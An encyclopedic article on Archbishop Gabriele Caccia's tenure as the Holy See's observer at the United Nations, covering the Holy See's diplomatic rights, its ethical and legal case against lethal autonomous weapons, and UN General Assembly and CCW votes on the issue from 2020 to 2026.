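# Archbishop Gabriele Caccia at the United Nations on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

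## Caccia's career and what a Holy See observer can do at the UN

Archbishop Gabriele Giordano Caccia is an Italian diplomat for the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. He headed its mission to the United Nations in New York from January 2020 to March 2026. During those years, his delegation took part in debates among governments there about weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and about rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in civilian life. The Holy See conducts diplomacy in its own name and is legally distinct from Vatican City, the small state around St Peter's.

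Caccia was born in Milan on 24 February 1958. He became a priest in 1983 and entered the papal diplomatic service in 1991, according to the US bishops' conference notice *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Appointment of Archbishop Caccia as Apostolic Nuncio*. After a first posting in Tanzania, he spent sixteen years in Rome at the Secretariat of State, the office that runs the pope's diplomacy. Benedict XVI sent him to Lebanon as nuncio in 2009, and Francis moved him to the Philippines in 2017. A nuncio is a papal ambassador who deals with the host government and also represents the pope to the local Church, as Courtney Mares explains in *Pope Leo XIV names Archbishop Caccia papal ambassador to United States*. Francis named Caccia to the UN post in November 2019. Leo XIV made him nuncio to the United States on 7 March 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments*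 (2026), and he has continued to speak about AI there.

He continued to work in New York after that day. The March newsletter of the Holy See Mission (2026) lists six more speeches by him, the last on 25 March, along with his farewell calls on the Secretary-General and the President of the General Assembly. The Holy See Press Office bulletin of 25 July 2026 announced the appointment of his successor, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, until then nuncio in the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Holy See texts from New York in the four months between those dates are by neither man.

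### The weapons and the words for them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This is a working description, as states have not agreed on a legal definition.

Suppose an army sends a drone to circle above a road for six hours and destroy military trucks. Nobody watches its video. In the third hour, a truck carrying families out of a shelled town comes down the road. The software matches its size and shape to those of a military truck, and the drone dives at it.

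International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already covers that strike. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and even when they attack a military target, they may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A 2025 draft resolution on LAWS, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025), reaffirms that armies must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. Few dispute that these rules exist, but they are hard to apply because the duties fall on people, and in the example the last person to make any judgment did so three hours before the truck appeared. Cordula Droege, chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised a similar concern at the Security Council in September 2025. According to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Open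 debate of the Security Council*, she warned that AI makes it more likely that users cannot understand, predict and control what a weapon does, and that such a weapon would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

The Holy See and many others want a standard of meaningful human control, under which a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. People disagree about how much control that takes. For example, an officer might know exactly what the software counts as a truck, limit the drone to ten minutes over a stretch of road that civilians have left, and be able to call it off. Some would say this officer is in control even though the drone still picks the truck, while others would want a person to approve the strike itself.

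Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, told an expert group in Geneva that the Holy See's delegation appreciated the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the draft, but would welcome more clarity about what they meant. Fourteen months later Caccia (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, described LAWS as weapons that operate "without meaningful human control" and urged states to prohibit them by treaty. He did not define the phrase, though the scope of the ban depends on it. For example, the ban would not cover the careful officer's drone if he counts as being in control.

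### What observer status allows

The Holy See became a Permanent Observer State at the UN on 6 April 1964. The head of its mission is also called the Permanent Observer, and Caccia held this post. For forty years the Holy See took part largely by invitation and courtesy. It could make speeches but had no right of reply, and it could circulate a paper only if a member state agreed to present the text as its own.

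The General Assembly put the arrangement on a firmer footing with resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004. The full text is in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, and an annex sets out ten rights and limits. The Holy See may

- speak in the Assembly's general debate and on any agenda item in plenary;
- reply to other speakers;
- have its communications circulated as official documents, with no intermediary;
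- raise points of order, but only about proceedings that involve the Holy See;
- co-sponsor draft resolutions and decisions that make reference to the Holy See.

It may not vote, and it may not put forward candidates.

Some of these rights are limited, as the Secretary-General explained in a note issued that August (United Nations, 2004). In plenary the Holy See speaks after the last member state on the list. It cannot move to adjourn or close a debate. It can never be the sole sponsor of a draft, and the Assembly acts on a draft the Holy See has co-sponsored only if a member state asks it to. The Holy See can co-sponsor only drafts that mention it, so co-sponsorship is of almost no use on weapons. The 2025 draft on LAWS, for example, does not mention the Holy See. Caccia could argue for such a text from the floor, circulate a paper about it and lobby the delegations that had votes, but he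 could not add the Holy See's name to it.

Archbishop Celestino Migliore, who held the New York post in 2004, said that the Holy See had chosen not to have a vote and that the resolution left it free to apply for full membership later. Since 1999 the advocacy group Catholics for Choice has campaigned against the Holy See's place at the UN, arguing that a religious organisation is not a state and that no other religion has the same standing. Governments did not take up that objection in 2004, when the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote (United Nations, 2004).

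The ban on voting does not apply at UN conferences open to "all States". The Holy See can take part in these like any member because it belongs to at least one of the UN's specialised agencies. It sits among the other participants in alphabetical order, votes, and can stand for election. If the Assembly called such a conference to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, the Holy See could vote on the text.

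### A year in the First Committee

Caccia made most of his New York statements about weapons in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Every member state has a seat on the committee, which meets each autumn and works in a fixed order. Delegations first give their views on the whole field in a general debate, then hold thematic discussions on subjects such as nuclear or conventional weapons. Finally, the committee acts on the draft resolutions.

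In 2025 the general debate ran from 8 to 17 October, the thematic discussions from 17 to 28 October, and the votes from 30 October to 6 November. Caccia gave his general statement on 17 October, the last day of the debate. The 2025 session produced sixty draft resolutions and four draft decisions. Three of the draft resolutions had titles about autonomous weapons or AI: one on lethal autonomous weapons systems, one on AI in the military domain, and one on the risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons.

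The committee scheduled its 2026 general debate to end on 14 October and set the deadline for draft resolutions at noon the next day. A delegation without a vote therefore does best to make its case early, while sponsors are still settling their wording, because by the last week it can only watch.

The committee makes a recommendation, and the full Assembly decides some weeks later. The Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on LAWS on 22 December 2023 and 2 December 2024. An adopted resolution does not oblige any government to give up a weapon. The 2025 text calls on states to finish, in Geneva, the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and places the subject on the next year's agenda.

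The First Committee is the only main committee of the General Assembly entitled to verbatim records, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. These records make it easier to establish who said what.

### A full party in Geneva

The Geneva talks that the Assembly keeps referring to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, not an observer. It acceded to the convention and its first four protocols on 16 June 1997, according to its declaration on joining the fifth (Holy See, 2005). *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes it among the 128 parties.

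As a party to the CCW, the Holy See can submit proposals in its own name. In December 2021 it submitted a working paper to the Sixth Review Conference on how to turn ethical concerns about LAWS into rules. Between review conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts does much of the work. Its chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft that he revises as delegations comment. Balestrero asked for clearer terms in that draft.

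The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This formally makes the Holy See the equal of the United States or Russia, but a veto is most useful to parties that want to prevent action, and the Holy See wants a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of no settled legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The Holy See has full rights in this forum but no vote in the one where a majority can adopt a text.

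### Who speaks where

Caccia gave none of the Holy See's speeches in Geneva. The Holy See has a separate mission there, which Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, whose title is also Permanent Observer, has led since June 2023 (Catholic News Agency, *Pope Francis appoints new permanent observer to the UN in Geneva*, 2023). He speaks on LAWS in the CCW and at meetings on other weapons treaties.

More senior officials come from Rome for major occasions, usually the high-level week in late September, when presidents and ministers address the General Assembly. They include Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Secretary for Relations with States, who is in effect the foreign minister, and Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, who ranks above him. In a September 2023 speech, Gallagher urged governments to put LAWS on hold while they negotiated an agreement (The Star, *Vatican presses world leaders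 at UN to work on rules*, 2023).

On 25 September 2025, the Security Council held an open debate on AI and international peace and security. In the published text of its speech, the Holy See (2025) called for an immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS, and for a binding treaty to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control. It warned that AI in nuclear command and control would add unknown risks to an already fragile deterrence. It also called replacing human judgment in matters of life and death a breach of "inviolable boundaries".

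Gallagher delivered this text, though readers could easily attribute it to Caccia because it is on the website of the mission he then led and gives a place and date but no speaker. The only diplomat it mentions is Parolin, in a footnote, because he had signed an earlier papal message on AI. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the official page for the recording of the meeting, lists Gallagher as a speaker. So does the September newsletter of the Holy See Mission (2025), which credits him with eight speeches between 22 and 30 September, three of them on the 25th.

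The mistake would do little to mislead a reader about policy. Gallagher warned the Council about "a new arms race marked by the integration of AI into military systems", and counted missile defence and equipment in space among those systems. Three weeks later Caccia used the same phrase in the First Committee, with "artificial intelligence" written out, and also mentioned outer space and missile defence. Gallagher opposed LAWS on the grounds that they lack a "unique human capacity for moral judgment", wording very close to a sentence Balestrero had used in Geneva in 2024, and Balestrero's footnote cites the 2021 working paper. The Holy See's diplomats reuse one another's wording. The mission's interns also attend UN meetings and write reports, which the mission reviews and sends to the Vatican.

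The text of the 17 October 2025 statement to the First Committee carries Caccia's name, so it is accurate to write that he told the committee what is in it. He chose to serve as the public voice of the Holy See's position, and he answered for it in front of other delegations. A speech of this kind cannot show whether he wrote the sentences or would have put them differently in private. In it he speaks of "the Holy See" and "my Delegation", and never says "I". In his message of 7 March 2026 on the move to Washington, by contrast, he writes for himself, of "both joy and a sense of trepidation" and of his own limitations.

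## The moral case against weapons that kill without human control

First Committee speeches rarely give autonomous weapons more than a paragraph, somewhere between nuclear arms and small arms, so the Holy See's reasoning is scattered over several texts. Put together, its New York statements from 2023 to 2025 contain an argument with four steps:

1. Killing in war can be lawful and moral only if someone judges the particular people and circumstances.
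2. Only a being with a conscience can make that judgment and answer for it.
3. Machines can never be "morally responsible subjects".
4. A weapon that kills without meaningful human control is therefore wrong in itself, however accurate it is.

The first step is partly legal, because IHL's duties of distinction and proportionality already call for judgments of this kind. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's observer in Geneva, argued in May 2014 that such judgments are "not reducible to technical matters of programming". The speech is in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2021), a collection that includes the Geneva mission's documents on LAWS. Tomasi also wanted to leave room for compassion, as when a soldier could lawfully shoot but does not. As the legal scholar Mauri points out in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*,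 no law obliges anyone to spare a legitimate target, so the appeal to compassion has only moral force.

The second step is clearest in the Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023). It says that only humans, who are "endowed with individual conscience", can ensure that deadly weapons are used in line with international humanitarian law. This argument uses a moral premise about human beings to support a conclusion about law. The legal rules on distinction and proportionality set out what attackers must do but do not mention conscience.

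The third step is philosophical, but the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) adds a legal claim, that LAWS can never be morally responsible subjects "capable of complying with international humanitarian ...". The moral and legal claims are separate, since a lift can comply with the building code without being morally responsible for its passengers.

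Tomasi made the moral argument most directly when he said that programming a weapon to obey the laws of war, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because no human being would take a meaningful part in the decision to kill. Mauri tests this with the example of a machine that kills an enemy combatant without breaking any rule or leaving any doubt about who is accountable. The Holy See would still object. Its diplomats seem to regard this as mainly an ethical matter. At the May 2025 informal consultations on LAWS, the Holy See spoke in the sessions on humanitarian and ethical considerations but not in the one on law, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

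The argument needs another premise to reach its conclusion. A rifle is not a morally responsible subject either, and nobody thinks that makes rifles wrong in themselves. To condemn autonomous weapons, one has to add that a person must judge each attack as it happens, and that approving a type of target hours earlier is not enough. Most of the serious disagreement is about this premise, which Mauri finds in the Geneva documents' call for human control in each particular engagement.

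### What came from Pope Francis

The New York statements draw on three texts by Francis. In September 2020, Francis told the General Assembly in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis* (Francis, 2020) that lethal autonomous weapons systems "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he denied that autonomous weapons could be morally responsible subjects and called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". The third text is his June 2024 speech to the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies.

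Much of the wording in the first two predates the papal texts. Crux's *Vatican official* (2018) reported that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, warned in Geneva in November 2018 of "altering irreversibly the nature of warfare, becoming more detached from human agency". Francis's message describes the human capacity for moral judgment as "more than a complex collection of algorithms". The Geneva mission had used those words in August 2021, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021), and Tomasi had said nearly the same in 2014. The Holy See called for human oversight in a Geneva speech in December 2021, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021), and The Star reported that Gallagher repeated the call at the General Assembly in September 2023. The phrase "morally responsible subjects" appears in the Holy See's *Statement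 at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023), delivered in New York six weeks before the date on the papal message.

The diplomats used these sentences first, the pope adopted them, and the diplomats then quoted him. By April 2024 the New York delegation was quoting the line on oversight with a footnote to Francis. Such footnotes identify who gave the words authority, but not reliably who used them first.

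*Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024) added a distinction between choosing and deciding. Francis said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which takes practical wisdom (the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy) and attention to values and duties as well as outcomes. In this sense, a drone makes a choice when it matches a vehicle's outline to that of a military truck, but whether to destroy the truck, given who might be inside, is a decision. Balestrero repeated the distinction in Geneva ten weeks later. Francis's own rule, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," is stricter than the distinction requires, because it forbids even the technical choice when the target is a person.

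### Distance, public conscience and landmines

The April 2024 statement repeats another of Francis's points, that fighting by remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility for it. Tomasi had argued in 2014 that a government that loses no soldiers faces few political consequences at home for going to war, and so has one less reason to hesitate.

Both points have some force, but neither is specifically about autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent still makes every decision, and may watch a house for days and see far more of the people in it than an artillery officer would. If distance is the problem, it is also an objection to many modern weapons that the Holy See does not ask states to ban. The argument is most useful as a warning about a trend toward full autonomy, where nobody is left to feel responsible at the moment of the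 attack.

A second supporting argument is legal. In October 2023 the Holy See said that autonomous weapons "violate the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The great military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states, which expected to be occupied, wanted them treated as combatants. Martens proposed a deliberately vague compromise under which, where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by international law as it follows from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

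Later treaties repeat the clause, including the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions and the CCW itself. For Mauri, it means that an act of war is not allowed merely because no treaty forbids it, and it gives the Holy See a way to turn a moral objection into a legal one. The Geneva mission alluded to the clause in April 2018 and cited it by name that August. McIntyre reported that in March 2019 Jurkovič asked how an autonomous weapon could respond to the dictates of public conscience.

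It is hard to say whose conscience counts. In 2024 Balestrero cited conferences on the subject, including one in Vienna that April, as signs of a growing public conscience. This treats public conscience as something observable, and opinion can change. Revulsion at a new weapon can also have poor motives. Mauri recalls that the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of the Church's bishops in 1139, banned the crossbow for a time. He links the ban to chivalric society's horror at a weapon that let a barely trained peasant shoot down a knight. The clause lets states take moral objections seriously where treaties don't address a weapon, but it is much less certain that the clause can forbid one that the military powers want to keep.

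On 24 October 2025, the Holy See (2025) told the First Committee that anyone, "especially innocent civilians", can set off a landmine by accident, and that "the same concern" applies to every weapon without meaningful human control. Like the user of such a weapon, the person who lays a mine does not choose its victim. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, a news report on Jurkovič's 2018 speech, describes the mine as the first autonomous weapon.

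But the fault that the delegation named, accidental activation, arises because a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier, and an autonomous weapon with good enough sensors might be able to. The concern would then be different. The comparison with mines works well against crude autonomous weapons but does little to show that an accurate one is wrong. To show that, the delegation would have had to stress that with both weapons no human being decides on the particular death.

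### Changes in the moral language

On 11 October 2023 the Holy See's delegation told the First Committee that giving machines the capacity to maim and kill autonomously was "not only legally questionable, but also morally abhorrent". At the committee's 2024 session the Holy See said the prospect "raises serious legal and moral concerns". In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) called human control over decisions of life and death a matter of legal accountability and "also a moral responsibility". The statement of 17 October 2025, the only one of the four with a named speaker, used the strongest language. In it, Caccia said these weapons "transgress every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all, ethical boundary".

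The tone softened in 2024 and hardened in 2025, and none of the texts explains why. The policy stayed the same. All four statements support a treaty by 2026, so the milder wording of 2024 does not indicate a retreat.

The legal claim changed more than the moral one. "Abhorrent" was already about as strong as moral language gets, but "legally questionable" is much weaker than saying that the weapons transgress every legal boundary. Taken literally, Caccia's sentence means such weapons are already unlawful, so a treaty would only confirm and help enforce an existing ban. Tomasi had argued differently in Geneva in April 2015, when he called IHL necessary but said it would be "insufficient" to approach the question from that perspective alone, according to Vatican Radio (2015). His argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on showing that every such weapon must break existing law.

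### Could a machine fight more lawfully than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, reversed the second step in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that soldiers have consciences and still commit war crimes, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, none of which a machine feels. A machine also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten of the troops questioned in Iraq reported unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against coded rules of war and block any that failed. He thought robots might in time behave better than people, though not perfectly.

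Tomasi answered this proposal by name in 2014. He conceded that people apply compassion and insight imperfectly in battle, but said that nobody can program or replace these qualities. He cited studies of soldiers' reluctance to kill, which sometimes saves an enemy's life. Mauri explains that once a target meets the conditions for attack, the software does not call the attack off unless some fact about the situation changes, whereas a soldier can simply decide not to shoot. The Geneva mission wrote in its 2015 paper that people can break the letter of a rule "to safeguard its spirit".

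These replies defend Tomasi's version of the argument better than the one the delegation used in New York. Tomasi allows that a machine might obey the law but still objects. The 2023 statement says that only beings with a conscience can keep the use of weapons lawful. This is partly a prediction about performance, which better software could refute. Mauri notes the same weakness in purely technical objections to LAWS, which lose their force once machines perform at least as well as people.

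Tomasi's version of the argument is hardest to defend if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose that in some future war the weapons would kill ten civilians where frightened soldiers would kill thirty. Anyone who holds that the weapons are wrong in themselves must accept twenty more deaths or deny that the comparison settles the matter. One could reply that armies would choose where to use the weapons and might fight more often if they had them, but Tomasi does not address the comparison in his speech. The freedom that lets a soldier spare an enemy out of compassion also lets soldiers kill prisoners, and both have to be weighed.

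### Who answers for the strike

Military writers who favour these weapons often dispute the unstated premise that someone must judge each attack as it happens. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes governing LAWS through certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Deveraux argues that humans always control such weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them. On this view, a commander who sends out an autonomous drone is responsible for what it does, much as he would be for a missile.

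The philosopher Robert Sparrow had challenged this view in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act in ways they did not foresee. The commander ordered the mission, but the machine picked the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. If it would be unfair to blame any of them, there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is unethical. Tomasi spoke of an "accountability vacuum" in his 2014 speech, and Francis gave the idea some support at the G7 when he said that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI would fully control whether it serves good ends.

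The gap is probably narrower than Sparrow supposed. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that he cannot predict it is reckless and can fairly be blamed. Governments could also make commanders legally answerable for whatever their autonomous weapons do. This leaves the case in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Ordinary weapons produce such cases too, for example when a guided bomb's fin jams. But the autonomous weapon may have worked exactly as built, which makes it harder to call the deaths an accident.

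The Holy See's case would hold even if lawyers completely closed the responsibility gap. In Mauri's reading, it rests on the relationship between one person and another, and on what a 2016 working paper calls "the discovery of the face of the other". In his later essay *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow also looked beyond blame and asked whether killing people by machine disrespects their humanity. The weakness of this argument is that it could also apply to ordinary artillery, since soldiers who fire a shell at a map reference twenty kilometres away don't see their victims' faces.

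### Missile defence and the limits of control

Many warships carry radar-guided guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles on their own. The crew may have only seconds to respond, so requiring a person to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. Such defensive systems are among the most common autonomous weapons, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025). The concern in the October 2025 statement extends to "all weapons systems that operate without meaningful human control and oversight", which, read literally, could include these guns.

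The moral argument gives no reason to ban weapons that target only objects such as missiles, because its first step is about judging people. Mauri limits his study to weapons that attack human beings, though he adds that those aimed at objects also raise legal questions. Weapons aimed at objects can also kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. It might be better to vary the required level of human control according to the weapon and its use, as *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* proposes. A gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea would then need less supervision than a drone searching for vehicles near a town.

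In April 2024 the delegation in New York spoke of LAWS that "lack the appropriate human control" but did not say what control would be appropriate. The Holy See's working paper of April 2016, submitted in Geneva, is more exact than the New York statements. As Mauri summarises it, a weapon is under meaningful human control if someone supervises it closely enough to at least call off the mission, the operator knows well everything it might do, and it works in surroundings that are "perfectly circumscribed and known". A weapon that acts too fast for a supervisor to step in counts as autonomous.

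The careful officer's ten-minute drone flight over an emptied road passes the first test if it leaves him time to react, and it may pass the second. It almost certainly fails the third, since nobody knows a road in a war zone perfectly. The 2016 paper would therefore forbid even this careful use and, on a strict reading, nearly any weapon that picks its own targets on land. The ship's gun would also fail because of its speed, unless the paper covers only human targets.

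These tests fill much of the gap, though they would create a ban so broad that few armies would accept it. The Holy See proposed the tests in 2016, but the First Committee statements of 2023 to 2025 do not repeat them, and Balestrero did not mention them when he asked for clearer terms in August 2024.

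## The call for a treaty by 2026 and the General Assembly's votes

Only a treaty could turn tests like these into binding rules for governments. From 2023, the Holy See's delegation in New York called for one by 2026, a deadline it took from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The table lists the Holy See's requests alongside what states did in the same year. Vote counts give those in favour, against and abstaining.

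| Year | What the Holy See asked for | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Named AI as a risk; did not mention LAWS | No General Assembly resolution on LAWS |
| 2021 | Human responsibility must be preserved | No resolution |
| 2022 | A moratorium, then an instrument to protect people from LAWS and keep all weapons under human control | Seventy states made a joint statement; no resolution |
| 2023 | A ban by 2026 | Resolution 78/241 (152–4–11) ordered a report |
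| 2024 | A ban by 2026 | Resolution 79/62 (166–3–15) set up talks in New York |
| 2025 | A ban by 2026, with no development or use in the meantime | First Committee passed draft L.41 (156–5–8), which sent the work back to Geneva |
| 2026 | After Caccia's departure, a moratorium and a treaty (in Geneva) | First Committee passed another resolution, with 163 in favour; CCW parties agreed to two more years of talks |

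### From half a sentence to a deadline

The Holy See's *First Committee General Debate* (2020), a speech its delegation gave in October, mentions AI in only half a sentence, which lists "the increased risks posed by artificial intelligence and cyber technology" among the reasons the world had become more dangerous. Most of the rest is about nuclear weapons. Less than four weeks earlier, Francis had warned the General Assembly about LAWS in his video message. The delegation quoted that message, but only on better uses for the money governments spend on arms.

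A year later, in the Holy See's *First Committee Debate of the 76th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2021), the delegation named armed drones and LAWS in a single sentence on "the ethical necessity to preserve human responsibility". It did not ask for a treaty on them, though just before that sentence it had praised the CCW as a durable agreement that could be developed further.

In October 2022 the Holy See urged states to consider a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems while they negotiated a legal instrument. The instrument would ban these systems from targeting humans and keep all weapons under meaningful human control. Seventy states also delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the same committee that year, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

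Guterres proposed the 2026 deadline in July 2023 in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. He repeated it on 5 October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Computer Weekly reported. Six days later, the Holy See welcomed his recommendation in the First Committee, quoting the brief. In an October 2024 statement, it said it "strongly welcomes" the same recommendation.

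Caccia himself backed the deadline in 2025. In a speech on protecting civilians, he strongly supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026" (Holy See, 2025). The published text, dated 22 May, names no speaker, but Catholic Review identifies him. In the First Committee on 17 October, he urged all member states to back the Secretary-General's call (Holy See, 2025). A week later the delegation added, in a Holy See text that names no speaker, that "all States must refrain from developing or employing" LAWS in the meantime. In 2022 it had only asked states to consider refraining.

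By then about fourteen months remained. Governments have banned a weapon that quickly before. In October 1996 Canada started the process that led to the landmine treaty, which states signed in December 1997. But they negotiated it outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In the same speech of 24 October 2025, the delegation complained that states had begun to withdraw from that treaty.

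### A moratorium, a ban, and a ban with regulation

In a moratorium, governments agree not to develop or use a weapon while they work out permanent rules. They can do this with a political promise, so a moratorium is quick to declare and easy to abandon. It also demands most from the states that are furthest ahead, since they must stop work while their rivals can catch up in secret. Much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, which inspectors cannot count from the air as they might count missile silos.

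A ban is permanent and binds the states that join it. It needs a clear boundary, because weapons outside it remain subject only to existing law. Under a simple ban, for example, a careful officer's ten-minute drone flight over an emptied road would be either unlawful or free of any new restriction.

Many supporters of a treaty want what is often called a two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others, for example by the kind of target, the area or the length of a mission. A drone might then be lawful only over an empty road and for ten minutes. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) notes that Guterres proposed an approach of this kind. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" these weapons when it addressed the First Committee on the same day as Caccia.

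The Holy See's 2022 request came closest to this. Besides the moratorium, it asked for a ban on targeting people and a general duty of human control, so the warship's gun could stay in service if the crew controlled it. From 2023 the delegation quoted only the part of Guterres's recommendation about prohibition, though in 2024 it asked for norms to ensure that autonomous weapons are "controlled solely by humans". The wording is odd, because a weapon that only humans control would not normally be called autonomous.

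The two approaches are closer than they look. A ban on every weapon without meaningful human control would in practice regulate the rest, because armies would have to keep them under control to stay within the law. But someone would still have to define that control, and in a two-tier treaty negotiators would do so in the second tier. By asking only for a ban, the delegation left out the part of the proposal most likely to provide the clearer terms it requested in Geneva.

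### What the Assembly decided

In all three of these years, the General Assembly asked for much less than a ban. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, its first on LAWS, it stressed that the subject was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. Computer Weekly noted that the resolution did not call for negotiations. It passed by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* compares the 152 votes in favour with the next year's total.

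A year later, the Assembly used resolution 79/62 to create a forum in New York where all states, including those outside the CCW, could discuss the weapons. The final vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

Twenty-one states, among them Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, sponsored the 2025 draft, L.41. It contains neither a ban nor the 2026 deadline, and it mentions Guterres's call for negotiations only in the preamble. It leaves the work to the CCW parties in Geneva and encourages further exchanges, but does not schedule another round in New York. It also says that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", which the Holy See does not concede for autonomous weapons in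 its First Committee speeches.

Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the First Committee passed the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), also from Stop Killer Robots, gives the previous year's vote as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The draft received five fewer votes in favour in 2025, but eight fewer delegations took part, and the share of participating delegations in favour rose slightly, from 91 to 92 per cent.

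In 2026 the number of supporting states rose again, to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These large majorities show that most governments want the discussion to continue, but they are a poor guide to how many would accept a particular ban, because none of the three resolutions from 2023 to 2025 required states to choose one.

### Two days in New York

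The talks that resolution 79/62 created took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and Spoljaric spoke at the opening, and successive sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The Holy See spoke once on each day. Reaching Critical Will's speakers' list identifies the Holy See's representative only as "Mr." A Holy See newsletter (2025) places Caccia at a UN dialogue on child labour on 13 May, the day of the ethics session. He might have attended both events, but there is no good reason to credit him with either speech on LAWS.

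The list also shows that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel spoke on the first day, after a briefing by the chair of the Geneva expert group. None of them spoke in the humanitarian or ethics sessions, the two in which the Holy See took part, though their delegates may have stayed to listen. In the ethics session, the Holy See spoke after nine states, including Austria, Mexico, Ireland and Costa Rica, which had long wanted a treaty.

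### Russia's reasons, and those of the United States

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), delivered in the First Committee, explains why Russia opposed the 2024 resolution as a whole and ten of its paragraphs individually. Among other objections, Russia argued that talks in New York would undermine the Geneva expert group, which includes the states that develop these weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests".

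Russia's other objections would apply in any forum. It said that autonomous weapons can do some tasks much better than human operators and make fewer mistakes, so a text that dwells on their dangers is one-sided. It also said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and needs no updating. Russia objected to "artificial deadlines" and denied that principles of humanity or the demands of public conscience could on their own justify a ban. Russia was addressing the resolution, not the Holy See, but this last objection also rejects the legal argument that the Holy See had based on the Martens clause.

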